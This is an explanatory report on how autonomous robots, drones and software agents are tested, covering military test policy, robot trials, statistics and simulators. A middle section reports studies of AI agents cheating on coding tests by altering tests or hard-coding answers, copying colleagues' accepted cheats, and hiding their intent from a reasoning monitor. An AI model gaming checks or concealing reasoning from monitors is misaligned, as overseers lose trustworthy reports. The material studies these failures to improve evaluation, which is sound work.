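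The manual's omission of reinforcement learning is a serious gap for mission decisions. Supervised learning, which the manual does cover, suits a detector that labels hikers in images, but developers often use reinforcement learning when a machine has to choose a sequence of actions, such as which gully to search next. The department's general rules for operational tests still apply to such a machine, but they give no guidance on handling behaviour learned this way.

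### Realistic missions and human baselines

The Department of Defense's nonbinding 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends mission-based testing. Testers place the machine in a realistic mission alongside other crewed and uncrewed equipment and expose it to several threats at once, because a drone might cope with radio jamming or smoke alone but get lost when it faces both.

To design such a mission, developers need to decide early how people will use the machine. According to the guidebook, this is difficult when the technology is changing quickly, and the tests are expensive, take a long time to organise, and may represent the enemy incompletely.

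The guidebook suggests deciding whether an autonomous system is good enough by comparing it with proven, measurable standards for people who do the same task. For the hiker search, a trained pilot could fly the same aircraft by remote control over the same ground, in the same eight combinations of conditions.

Suppose the pilot also succeeds on 64 of 80 flights, so the average success rates give no reason to prefer either the pilot or the autonomous drone. The pilot's failures, however, are spread evenly, with two in each combination. On windy nights the pilot finds 16 of 20 hikers and the drone finds 8. In all other conditions the drone finds 56 of 60 and the pilot finds 48. A rescue service that used the pilot on windy nights and the drone the rest of the time could expect to succeed on 72 of 80 flights, or 90 per cent.

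The guidebook lists several limits of human standards. A suitable standard may not exist, or may not apply to a machine. Some standards depend on judgement, which can vary between experts. Human standards are also hard to adapt to a machine that does something no person does, such as watching a whole valley at once. The department is still developing tools for the method.

### When the enemy learns from the test

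Suppose border guards use the same drone to look for people crossing a mountain. Its average success rate in the test was 80 per cent, but on windy nights over snow it succeeded on only three flights out of ten. Unlike a lost hiker, a smuggler may try to avoid detection, and one who learns of this weakness will cross in those conditions.

An opponent who can choose the conditions changes the operational profile after the test. If every crossing takes place in the drone's worst conditions, its success rate falls to about 30 per cent. The average from the test can therefore be misleading even if testers measured the success rate correctly in each set of conditions.

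If every drone in a fleet runs the same learned model, an enemy who fools one can probably fool them all, for example with a jacket pattern that hides a person. Manual 5000.101 therefore calls for tests against attempts to deceive the model, poison its data or extract information from it. These tests can reveal weaknesses but can't establish the worst case, because a real enemy may find a better attack than the testers did.

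Engineers fixed the vulnerabilities that one team found when testing the Blackjack's computer security, but a second team then found new ones. The second test covered more equipment, which may explain some of the new vulnerabilities. The equivalent repair for a learned detector is to retrain it, which creates a new configuration with weaknesses that nobody has looked for yet.

Testers also struggle to represent existing threats. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon is developing validated, detailed models of them. The Navy lacks a moving target that accurately imitates a diesel-electric submarine, and recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two validated threat models to test against. An easy test can make a system look better than it is. Defense Daily's *Testing Of Littoral Ship's Mine Hunting System Unrealistic,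 Pentagon Office Says* reports that DOT&E found unrealistic tests had inflated the reliability figures of an earlier uncrewed minehunting vehicle.

Because of these problems, systems should be tested repeatedly against an opposing force that is free to change its tactics between tests. Changing tactics are a concern for armies and border forces, though rescue services can largely ignore them. Evaluators should report the average success rate, the success rate in the worst tested conditions, and the date of the most recent test.

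### Fewer testers and fewer public results

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E assessed the testing of 26 systems, most of them not autonomous, and judged it adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. It had enough evidence to assess the effectiveness of only 11 systems, and found four of them effective. Over the previous nine years, it had found 53 per cent effective. With only 11 systems, a result this low would occur about one time in five even if nothing had changed, so it is weak evidence that systems are getting worse.

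The office now has less capacity to evaluate systems. In its fiscal 2025 report, it mentions recent cuts to the testing workforce, plans to study which skills are now missing, and asks for more specialists in software and data analysis to test AI. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports a government watchdog's finding that, because of staff cuts, weapons were reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls in effectiveness.

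DOT&E wants to make more use of data from other sources by reducing or removing the divisions between contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests, and by building diagnostic tools into software. This could provide far more data on learned components, including data from every version. It could also weaken the evidence if analysts treat a contractor's demonstration as equal to a mission flown by ordinary users against an opposing force. In its 2015 report, the office favoured combining such data, but only with statistical methods that account for the difference in realism.

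The Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons testing reports in August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon says that cuts to the test office will save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes. The public knows that the Blackjack completed 19 of 45 missions because DOT&E released its report. Outsiders may never see the equivalent figures for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

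## Evidence from controlled trials of robots and software agents

Published military tests reveal little about machines that learn. Races, laboratory trials and tests of software agents provide more detail, often under better-controlled conditions.

### Two races across the desert

In March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed 142 miles of desert fastest, provided it took less than ten hours. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) records that none of the 13 participating vehicles got beyond mile 7.4. All therefore counted equally as failures under the outcome rule, although they failed in very different ways. One flipped over at its first right-angle turn. Another stopped halfway up a steep hill with too little throttle to climb it. A third got stuck on a football-sized rock after officials had paused it to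 let a recovery truck pass.

DARPA repeated the race in October 2005 with a $2 million prize and a 132-mile route. It revealed the route to each team only two hours before the start and kept teams out of the area for the preceding ten weeks (DARPA, 2006). Staff followed each vehicle in a truck with a remote emergency stop. Five of the 23 vehicles completed the route, four of them within the time limit. The fastest, Stanford University's Stanley, took 6 hours 53 minutes and beat the next vehicle by about 11 minutes.

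The fifth vehicle, TerraMax, shows why finishing and succeeding need separate definitions. Officials stopped it at sunset after about 80 miles, for the safety of the crew behind it, and let it continue the next morning. Somebody also added five gallons of diesel. It finished at an average of 10.2 miles an hour, which implies nearly 13 hours of driving.

DARPA concluded that the race had demonstrated "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily useful speeds and distances. One success is enough to show that this is possible, but it is very weak evidence of reliability. Each vehicle ran the race once, and one success in one attempt shows only that the vehicle's success rate is at least 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. DARPA acknowledged that nobody had yet built a vehicle that could operate safely in all environments, especially close to people in cities.

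The agency had picked its finalists partly by their runs on a 2.5-mile course at a speedway, which correlated highly with performance in the race. But a short course can't show whether a vehicle will last over a long one. A vehicle that gets stuck at random once every 23 miles on average will complete 2.5 miles about 90 per cent of the time and 132 miles about 0.3 per cent of the time. Repeating the full race would have given better evidence, but the 2005 event cost $7.8 million excluding the prize, or about $340,000 for each vehicle that started.

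### Blind trials in the laboratory

A robot arm at a table can repeat a task 50 times in a few days. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) used repeated trials to compare two ways of training a policy, the learned program that turns camera images into movements. The team trained some policies from scratch on a single task. It first trained others on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of hundreds of tasks, then fine-tuned them on the task being tested.

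The trial covered eight physical tasks. Three were short tasks, such as turning a mug the right way up, that had been part of the fine-tuned models' earlier training. The other five were new and long. In one, the robot had to core an apple, take a knife out of its holder, unsheathe it, slice the apple, wipe the knife and put it back. Each policy attempted each task 50 times in each set of conditions, for 1,800 runs in total.

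For every starting position, evaluators ran each policy once, in random order, before moving to the next. They did not know which policy was running. To put the objects back in the same places, they matched the live camera picture to a transparent image of the intended scene. Without these precautions, an evaluator who expected one policy to win could have given it slightly easier starts, and a change in lighting could have affected one policy more than the other.

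Evaluators recorded success or failure and filled in a checklist of milestones, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff then rechecked about 27 per cent of nearly 2,700 runs, including some from earlier rounds. Their answers differed from the original ones on 2.3 per cent of the success scores and 6.3 per cent of the checklist questions. Scoring errors of this size hardly matter when one policy succeeds 30 percentage points more often than another, but they would greatly weaken a claimed success rate of 99 per cent.

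The fine-tuned models had a clearly higher success rate on two of the five new tasks and clearly completed more milestones on four, so the milestones showed differences that the success rates did not. The policy trained only on setting a breakfast table never succeeded at that task.

The team also changed the conditions by moving to other robot stations, using unfamiliar objects and adding clutter. Performance fell on most tasks, but the fine-tuned models kept their overall advantage on familiar tasks. In simulated versions of 16 familiar tasks, the fine-tuned models were clearly better on three in normal conditions and on ten in changed conditions. The team limited the chance of a false finding to 5 per cent for each task separately, so one false finding among the 16 would not be surprising, but ten would be.

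These trials were designed to compare policies, so their success rates do not estimate how often either kind of robot would succeed in a home kitchen. The team aimed for tasks that robots would complete about half the time, because success rates can't distinguish two policies that both always succeed or both always fail. For the same reason, it avoided changes in conditions that would make most runs fail.

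The statistics also do not cover variation between training runs, since they describe particular trained versions. After the physical trials, the team found that a coding error had mis-scaled some of the training data. Repeating the trials would have cost too much, so the team checked a corrected model in simulation. It performed about the same as the original in normal conditions and better in changed ones. The physical results remain valid for the configuration tested, but the team would no longer build that configuration.

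*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) reports a smaller blinded trial in which five policies each made three attempts from each of 28 starting layouts, for a total of 420 runs. The researchers had dropped five other layouts because they could not reproduce them reliably when resetting. They did this before scoring, so they could not have chosen the exclusions to suit the result. They calculated uncertainty from the 28 layouts rather than the 420 runs because attempts from the same layout are not independent.

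### Trials in ordinary places

Testers can cover fewer scenes when they control each one more tightly. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities instead chose their own scenes and tasks, but had to run two anonymous policies back to back from closely matched starting positions. They gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and stated which they preferred. They made 612 such comparisons among seven policies.

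To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The pairwise ranking agreed better with the ranking from all these runs than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This supports testing on varied tasks, but the check favours RoboArena because both rankings used the same tasks and evaluators. The evaluators also made up the tasks themselves instead of drawing them from an operational profile.

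A ranking does not show how often the best policy succeeds. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported both rankings and success rates from 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. The study tested five policies built for robots and three general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in September and October 2026. MolmoAct2 ranked above the other four robot policies in all six task categories but completed 6 to 13 per cent of its runs, depending on the category. No system exceeded 13 per cent in any category. The systems succeeded 30.7 per cent of the time on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest and 0.4 per cent of the time on those rated hardest.

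The same robot policies did much better on some fixed tasks after fine-tuning. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded with the same robot in the same place as the test, and then had 25 attempts at it. π0.5 succeeded in 93.6 per cent of its attempts at five tasks for a two-armed robot. On a humanoid robot, no policy completed any of the five tasks. The gap between 93.6 and 13 per cent reflects differences between the tasks as well as distribution shift. The ranking of policies also changed substantially after fine-tuning, so a buyer could not have used the first ranking to choose a policy to fine-tune.

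Some of these figures look more certain than they are. Where π0.5 succeeded in all 25 attempts, the published result is 100 per cent with a standard error of zero, but 25 successes in a row support only a claim that the success rate is at least about 89 per cent. Some of the reported success rates of zero are based on fewer than 25 attempts. Evaluators stopped one policy after a single attempt at a drawer task, and another after nine attempts at a microwave task, because continuing was unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues counted the remaining attempts as failures. This is sensible for a decision about deployment, since a robot that is too dangerous to test is not ready for use, but the resulting zero reflects a safety judgement rather than a rate measured over 25 attempts.

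All this took up to 30 full-time operators. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the work by comparing the pairs of policies whose order was most uncertain. This method reached about 90 per cent agreement with the full ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, whereas choosing pairs evenly took roughly 1,000.

### When a trial may stop early

Testers also save work by stopping once the result is clear, but repeating an ordinary significance test until it comes out positive raises the risk of a false positive. If two policies are equally good, a tester who runs a test at the 5 per cent level five times, evenly spaced through a large trial, and stops at the first positive result will wrongly find a difference about 14 per cent of the time. With ten tests, the figure is about 19 per cent.

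In a sequential test, the tester decides before the trial begins how to divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of a false finding among the looks at the data. With five looks, the tester could use a 1 per cent level each time. The chance of at least one false finding can't exceed the sum of the chances at each look, so it stays at or below 5 per cent.

This simple division wastes some of the permitted error, because the looks share most of their data. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a more efficient test called STEP for comparing two success rates. The testers first choose α, the total permitted error, and N, the largest number of trials they are willing to run with each policy. They run the policies in pairs. A computer works out in advance which combinations of successes should end the trial after each pair, subject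 to the condition that, for equally good policies,

probability of a false finding by pair n ≤ nα / N.

With α at 5 per cent and N at 50, the allowance grows by 0.1 percentage points per pair. Suppose the new policy succeeds and the old one fails in each of the first four pairs. If both policies have the same success rate p, the probability of this is [p(1 − p)]⁴, which is at most 0.25⁴, or 0.39 per cent. The allowance after four pairs is 0.40 per cent, so a rule that stops only for this result would be valid. If the results are more mixed, the trial continues. If it reaches 50 pairs without a clear difference, the testers draw no conclusion.

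Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to robot trials that had already run to their full length. Two versions of a towel-folding policy had succeeded in 56 and 92 per cent of 50 attempts each, and STEP would have stopped the comparison after 19 attempts each. Raising the maximum to 500 attempts would have moved the stopping point only to 23. In another trial, one policy wiped up a spill in 80 per cent of attempts with a familiar towel and mug, but in 28 per cent with different ones. STEP needed eight attempts in each condition to detect that drop. The test was inconclusive for two policies that succeeded in 68 and 76 per cent of 100 attempts each.

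Like the calculations for the rescue drone, STEP assumes that trials are independent and that neither policy changes during testing. The first assumption is questionable for the towel trial, which used each of five starting positions ten times.

Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the difference between the policies, because a trial is most likely to stop during a lucky streak. A rescue service that only has to choose the better of two detectors can accept this exaggeration. If it also needs to know how often the drone succeeds in snow, or whether the drone ever flies too close to people, the service should fly every planned mission.

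### Checking the final state of a computer

A software agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, such as repairing a program or changing a flight booking. Testers can run an agent thousands of times and restore the computer exactly after each run. They usually score the final state by checking whether a file has the right contents, a database holds the right booking, or a program passes its tests. These are mission outcomes, like a delivered parcel, and checking them takes almost no effort.

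The score is only as good as the check. If an agent's true success rate is s, and the check passes a share a of correct results and a share b of incorrect ones, the reported success rate is

s × a + (1 − s) × b.

If a check passes 95 per cent of correct results and 10 per cent of incorrect ones, an agent that really succeeds 60 per cent of the time will score 61 per cent, because the two kinds of error almost cancel. But an agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time will score 27 per cent, about a third more than its true rate.

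An agent that does nothing can pass some checks. In a test of 100 airline requests, for example, 80 might require a change to the database and 20 might break the airline's rules, so that the agent should refuse them and leave the database unchanged. If testers check only the final database, an agent that crashes immediately will score 20 per cent. Testers can easily find this fault by scoring a program that does nothing.

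### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent may also pass a check by means its instructions forbid. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems from ImpossibleBench. Each problem's tests deliberately include one wrong answer, so every correct program fails a test. Agents were told not to alter the tests or tailor code to particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by either forbidden method.

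Across 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, the rate of cheating depended heavily on what the agents could see. About 80 per cent of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In another, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in a team without that sentence or any earlier work to look at. In teams where agents could read one another's programs, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a colleague's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

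These percentages do not estimate how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, because every problem had a faulty test that correct work could not pass, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time, and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments are still good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss behaviour that appears when they share work. Testers should therefore record the files and messages an agent can see as part of the test conditions.

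Cheating can also make a worse agent rank above a better one. Suppose ten of a benchmark's 100 tasks have faulty tests. An honest agent solves 80 of the 90 sound tasks, reports the ten faults and scores 80. A second agent solves 75 of the sound tasks, cheats on the ten faulty ones and scores 85, so it ranks higher even though it is less capable and less honest.

### What the remedies cost

As a stricter check, Vaid recommends accepting a program only after it passes tests that the agent can't see, though none of the experiments tried this. Code that returns a memorised answer for one visible input should fail on other inputs. But each hidden test could itself contain a mistake. If one test in 100 has a wrong expected answer, a set of 50 has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one such test, and would then reject every correct program. For databases, testers can catch unwanted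 side effects by comparing every record instead of just the booking. They must then decide which differences are harmless, such as a new time stamp or an equally good seat.

Testers can also restrict the means an agent may use, but a written rule is not enough by itself. Agents in Vaid's experiments cheated even though the instructions always banned it. Because every group was given this rule, the experiments don't measure how much cheating it prevented. A note saying that the visible test was faulty reduced copying from 86 to 44 per cent with GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna.

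Technical limits are stronger than instructions. An agent without permission to edit the test file can't pass by rewriting it, although it can still tailor its program to the tests. Such limits may also block legitimate work, such as repairing the tests. Enforcing rules about how a system completes its task can also be expensive in the physical world. DARPA leased 30 pickup trucks to follow the robot vehicles in its desert race and make sure they drove safely and without help.

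The remaining option is to review how the agent reached its result. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submitted code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats, which would be enough to correct nearly all of the scores. The review did much less to change behaviour. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, almost always marked "rejected", 59 cheated anyway. An honest colleague's warning in the team chat was more effective if it came early. When nobody had labelled the cheat, a warning cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18, but once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

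Reviewers can also mistake honest submissions for cheating. For the main results, Vaid used a program to flag suspicious submissions, then had AI models read them without being told the experimental condition. In the first experiment, only 78 per cent of the flagged submissions were real cheats. After a revision, this rose to at least 99.4 per cent in each of the next six experiments.

The AI models also read a random tenth of the submissions that the program had not flagged. The same plan would save time for human reviewers. If the program flags 100 of 1,000 runs and each takes ten minutes to read, a person needs 167 hours to read them all but only 32 hours to read the flagged ones and a tenth of the rest. However, the sample can miss cheating. If the 900 unflagged runs include 18 cheats, the sample has about a 15 per cent chance of containing none of them.

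Review becomes less reliable if developers also use it for training. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read an agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. Testers should therefore keep at least one method of review out of training, even though developers will lose a useful training signal.

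### From files to physical machines

Exact checks of the final state rarely work for robots. A program can read every entry in a database, but judging whether a towel is properly folded takes camera images or a person. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 ways of judging robots and found that cheaper, quicker judgements reveal less about the task. People come closest to judging what the task was meant to achieve, but their time is expensive. A fixed rule is cheap and repeatable if the testers know where every object is, but simple true-or-false checks of the final state have these advantages only in simulation. Models trained as judges can score any number of videos cheaply, but they may fail on scenes unlike their training data.

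Hidden tests also take far longer on a physical machine. Once an agent has written a program, testers can run it on 50 new inputs in seconds, but testing a rescue drone in 50 new conditions requires at least 50 more flights. Testers also cannot always undo a robot's mistakes. They can delete a bad program and restore the database, but Wan and colleagues point out that a single wrong action by a robot can damage hardware. A person or a monitoring system therefore has to judge the robot while it is still moving.

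Robots, like software agents, can succeed by improper means. In the hiker search, testers know the volunteer's true position from a satellite receiver. If that device also transmits, a drone with learned software could learn to rely on its radio signal. It would then find the volunteer and score 1 on every flight, but might never find a lost hiker who carried no transmitter. Testers can check for this by replacing the transmitter with a silent recorder on some flights and hiding a second transmitter in an empty gully on others. At ten flights a day, ten such checks would take one day. If the drone heads for the empty gully, its earlier successes are no longer evidence that it can find people.

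## Evidence from simulated missions

A rescue service that flies ten tests a day needs a month to complete 299 flights, but a computer can simulate that many searches overnight. It can also simulate missions that would be too dangerous or too rare to fly. The results come from a simulated drone and mountain, so testers first have to find out how far they apply to real ones.

### Mixing real and simulated parts

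Simulations differ in which parts are real. Military testers call a mission live if real people operate real equipment, virtual if real people operate simulated equipment, and constructive if a computer simulates both. They can combine the three.

| Mix | Hiker search | What it can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Real drone, operator and volunteer | The whole system | Conditions too rare or dangerous to arrange |
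| Virtual | Real operator, simulated drone | Whether the operator notices errors and steps in | Real sensing and flight |
| Constructive | Everything simulated | Thousands of searches in chosen conditions | Human behaviour that nobody modelled |
| Live and constructive | Real drone that receives the position of a simulated helicopter | Avoidance, without risk to a crew | Whether the camera would see a real helicopter |

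DOT&E supports work on test networks that join live, recorded and simulated elements in any combination. A learned component's test results can depend on which of these elements supplies its inputs. A detector trained on photographs may fail on simulated snow that looks real to a person, or succeed because the simulated snow lacks the glare that causes it to make errors outdoors.

### Pairing simulated missions with live ones

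Testers validate a simulator for a stated use, such as ranking two drones or estimating a success rate. They fly some real missions, recreate each one in the simulator, and compare the results mission by mission.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use such pairs to correct a large set of simulated results. In its simplest form, their estimate is

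real success rate ≈ success rate in many extra simulations + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

Suppose the rescue drone flies 40 searches and finds the hiker on 30. It succeeds on 36 of the matching simulations and on 88 per cent of 2,000 further ones. The simulator overstated success by 15 percentage points on the pairs, so the corrected estimate is 73 per cent. How precise that is depends on which missions disagreed:

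| Result of the 40 pairs | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 30 | 27 |
| Only the simulation succeeds | 6 | 9 |
| Only the real flight succeeds | 0 | 3 |
| Both fail | 4 | 1 |
| Corrected estimate | 73% | 73% |
| Live flights alone that would be as precise | 58 | 27 |

With simulator A, the 40 live flights give an estimate as precise as 58 live flights would give alone. Simulator B lowers that equivalent number to 27, so the testers would do better to ignore it. Both simulators have the same overall success rate, but B is poor at predicting which searches fail. The correction helps only if the differences between paired simulated and live results vary less than the live results do.

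Badithela and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, simulated and real scores correlated at 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25 per cent. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20 per cent. When they excluded the hardest starting position for the general policy, the correlation fell to about zero and the method saved no trials. The policy performed well from the remaining positions, and the simulated scores did not predict the small differences between them.

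*Sim2Val* (2025) reports much larger savings for driving, using a related method that adjusts the weight given to simulated results. Its simulator rebuilds scenes from recorded drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 paired samples gave an estimate as precise as one from 807 real samples alone. Badithela and colleagues warn that the intervals from this kind of method can be too narrow when there are few pairs. In their own check, which used one simulator in place of reality, the intervals missed the true value more often as the number of simulations grew.

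### Does simulated success predict real success?

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) ran five systems on 45 tabletop layouts, each in simulation and on a low-cost robot arm. Four were learned policies, and the fifth was an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to move the arm and used one of those policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
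|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The simulator ranked all five systems correctly, which a random ordering would do once in 120 times. It was much worse at estimating success rates. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the best system would have passed in simulation and clearly failed on the real table. Of the 67 attempts on which the two results differed, 57 succeeded only in simulation. Hickok traces much of the gap to a plastic bin that was far lighter in reality than in simulation and was easily knocked aside. Averaged over the five systems, the difference between paired simulated and real results had a variance of about 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the real results alone, so the simple correction would have made these estimates less precise.

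Simulated success can be lower than real success, so Hickok's advice to treat it as an upper bound does not hold for other simulators. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case, although simulation ranked three policies correctly on both tasks. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes every time in reality but 34 per cent of the time in simulation. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the better of two policies in simulation was also better in reality in eight of nine comparisons, but simulated and real success rates differed by 31 points on average.

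Simulators can get even the ranking of policies wrong. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real runs of five policies. The average correlations between simulated and real success were 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. One simulator, VLA-Arena, ranked the policies in the same order as the real runs when testers reworded the instructions, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when they changed the lighting or blurred the image. The real ranking is uncertain, because each policy made only five real attempts at each task under each type of change. Still, a simulator that ranks policies well under one kind of change may rank them badly under another. The highest correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.88 after the researchers fine-tuned the policies on a little data from that simulator, probably because its images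 were no longer unfamiliar to the policies.

How closely simulated results match real ones also depends on the type of task. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation between the two of 0.96 on general handling tasks, but 0.74 across all tasks. A policy that put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70 per cent of real attempts never succeeded in simulation.

The most serious disagreement between simulated and real results concerns harm. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in four settings and measured both task success and violations of safety rules. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success but 0.09 for violation rates. With twelve pairs of results, a correlation of 0.09 is consistent with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a moderate positive one, but it gives no reason to trust the simulated violation rates. The simulator did reproduce one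 unsafe behavior, in which a policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer, so testers could use it to discover that behavior but not to estimate how often harm would occur. A simulator that predicts how often the drone finds hikers needs separate validation before anyone uses it to predict how often the drone flies too close to them.

### Errors in the simulator

Sometimes a simulated mission fails because of the simulator. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that places a can in a basket and lets go. Within a few thousandths of a second, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres a second, the can flies out, and the benchmark records a failure. The physics software had wrongly calculated that the can was about two centimetres inside the basket's thin wall, and had pushed it out in a single step.

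On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained such an error. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway, so the true success rate in simulation was anywhere from 76 to 98.5 per cent. After Zhou and colleagues changed one threshold in the physics software, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before. The ranking of five models in the repaired simulator followed their ranking on a real robot. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations had failed in the same way, so its designers could have found the fault by examining failures of a program that was known to work.

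Other simulators are learned, so engineers don't have to build every object by hand. A world model is a neural network trained to predict what follows an action, such as the next camera image. *RoboWorld* (2026) replayed tasks from RoboArena inside a world model, and its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's real-world scores. But Hickok cites research showing that released world models often predict success for attempts that failed in reality. A model trained mostly on successful demonstrations might well make this error, since its training data would contain few failures.

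A policy can also learn to exploit a world model's mistakes. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), policies trained in three rebuilt world models scored 3.79 to 5.13 inside those models, while the comparison policies scored 2.07 in theirs. The higher-scoring policies then fell over in every episode in a conventional physics simulator. Testers should therefore keep the simulator used for evaluation separate from the one used for training. Policies from the two most badly damaged world models never fell in the physics simulator, because they stood still and ignored every command. Testers who counted only falls would have ranked these policies among the best.

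### Sampling rare hazards

Suppose a helicopter crosses the drone's path in 1 of 10,000 searches. A run of 1,000 ordinary simulations has a 90 per cent chance of containing no helicopter at all. Testers can instead put one in half of the simulations and then correct for having made it so common. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each simulated failure gets the weight

weight = (true probability of the conditions) / (probability in the simulation).

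With a helicopter present, the weight is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the drone hits the helicopter in 50 of the 500 simulations that include one, the estimated failure rate is

(50 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 missions.

Multiplying the 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting a helicopter by the 1 in 10 chance of then hitting it gives the same answer, 1 in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about five million missions to produce 50 such collisions. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for chance in the 50 failures, runs from about 0.75 to 1.3 in 100,000.

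This estimate covers only collisions with helicopters. The 500 simulations without a helicopter have a weight of about 2 each, so a single failure among them would add 1 in 500 to the estimated rate, which is 200 times the original estimate. Even if all 500 succeed, they rule out only failure rates above 0.6 per cent in ordinary conditions.

The narrow interval is also valid only if the assumed encounter frequency of 1 in 10,000 searches is right. If helicopters really cross the drone's path in 1 of 1,000 searches, the collision rate is 1 in 10,000, and more simulations would only make the wrong answer look more precise. A better estimate of the encounter frequency has to come from outside the simulator, for example from flight records. At the assumed frequency, a rescue service would need records of about 100,000 searches to expect ten encounters. Badithela and colleagues note the same problem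 in work that used importance sampling to assess self-driving software, where errors in modelling real conditions bias the resulting guarantee.

A hazard that nobody imagined has a simulated probability of zero, and no weight can correct for that. Suppose the simulation omits cables strung across a valley for forestry work, which are present in 1 of 5,000 searches, and the drone hits them half the time when they are. The simulation would then miss 1 failure in every 10,000 searches, ten times the estimate for helicopters. Testers can look for missing hazards by reading accident reports and asking pilots, but they cannot calculate how many they have missed.

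The 1 in 10 chance of a collision comes from the simulator too. If the drone's learned detector recognises simulated helicopters more easily than real ones, the real chance will be higher. Low correlations like the one for violations in *MANIGUARD* are a reason to check the estimate with live flights near a harmless substitute, such as a second small drone.

### Recorded driving and its limits

Developers of driverless cars often avoid the work of simulating a whole drive by feeding a planner sensor data from a human's drive and measuring how far its choices differ from the driver's. This is an open-loop test because the planner's choices have no effect on the data it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the car moves as the planner directs, so the planner's earlier choices affect the data it receives later.

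Two planners can get identical open-loop scores and drive very differently. Suppose each of them aims one centimetre too far left every tenth of a second, but planner A also corrects a tenth of any distance it has already drifted, while planner B corrects nothing. If e is the car's distance from the right path, then at each step

A: new e = 0.9e + 1 cm

B: new e = e + 1 cm.

On recorded data, every step starts from the human driver's position, so e starts at zero each time and both planners are wrong by one centimetre. In a closed loop, A never drifts more than 10 centimetres, while B is a metre off after ten seconds and may be in the next lane. This difference doesn't appear on recorded data because neither planner ever starts from a position that needs correcting. By drifting, a learned planner also creates its own distribution shift, because careful human drivers supply few examples of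 a car a metre out of place.

Open-loop scores can also be too harsh. A planner that waits two seconds longer at a junction than the human did will be many metres from the recorded position, even if waiting was safe.

Closed-loop tests also have a weakness, because the simulator must generate everything the recording doesn't contain. The simulator in *Sim2Val* can generate new camera views when the car leaves its recorded path. But if the car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind will drive straight through it unless somebody has modelled how the driver behind would react.

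The same limit applies to a proposal by Porter and colleagues for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They would treat such a system like a medical resident, letting it begin work under supervision with its least risky ability while it records what it would have done with its riskier abilities. Those records are open-loop evidence, so they can show that the system would have made a bad choice, but not whether it would have recovered.

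### The missions that the F-35 could not fly

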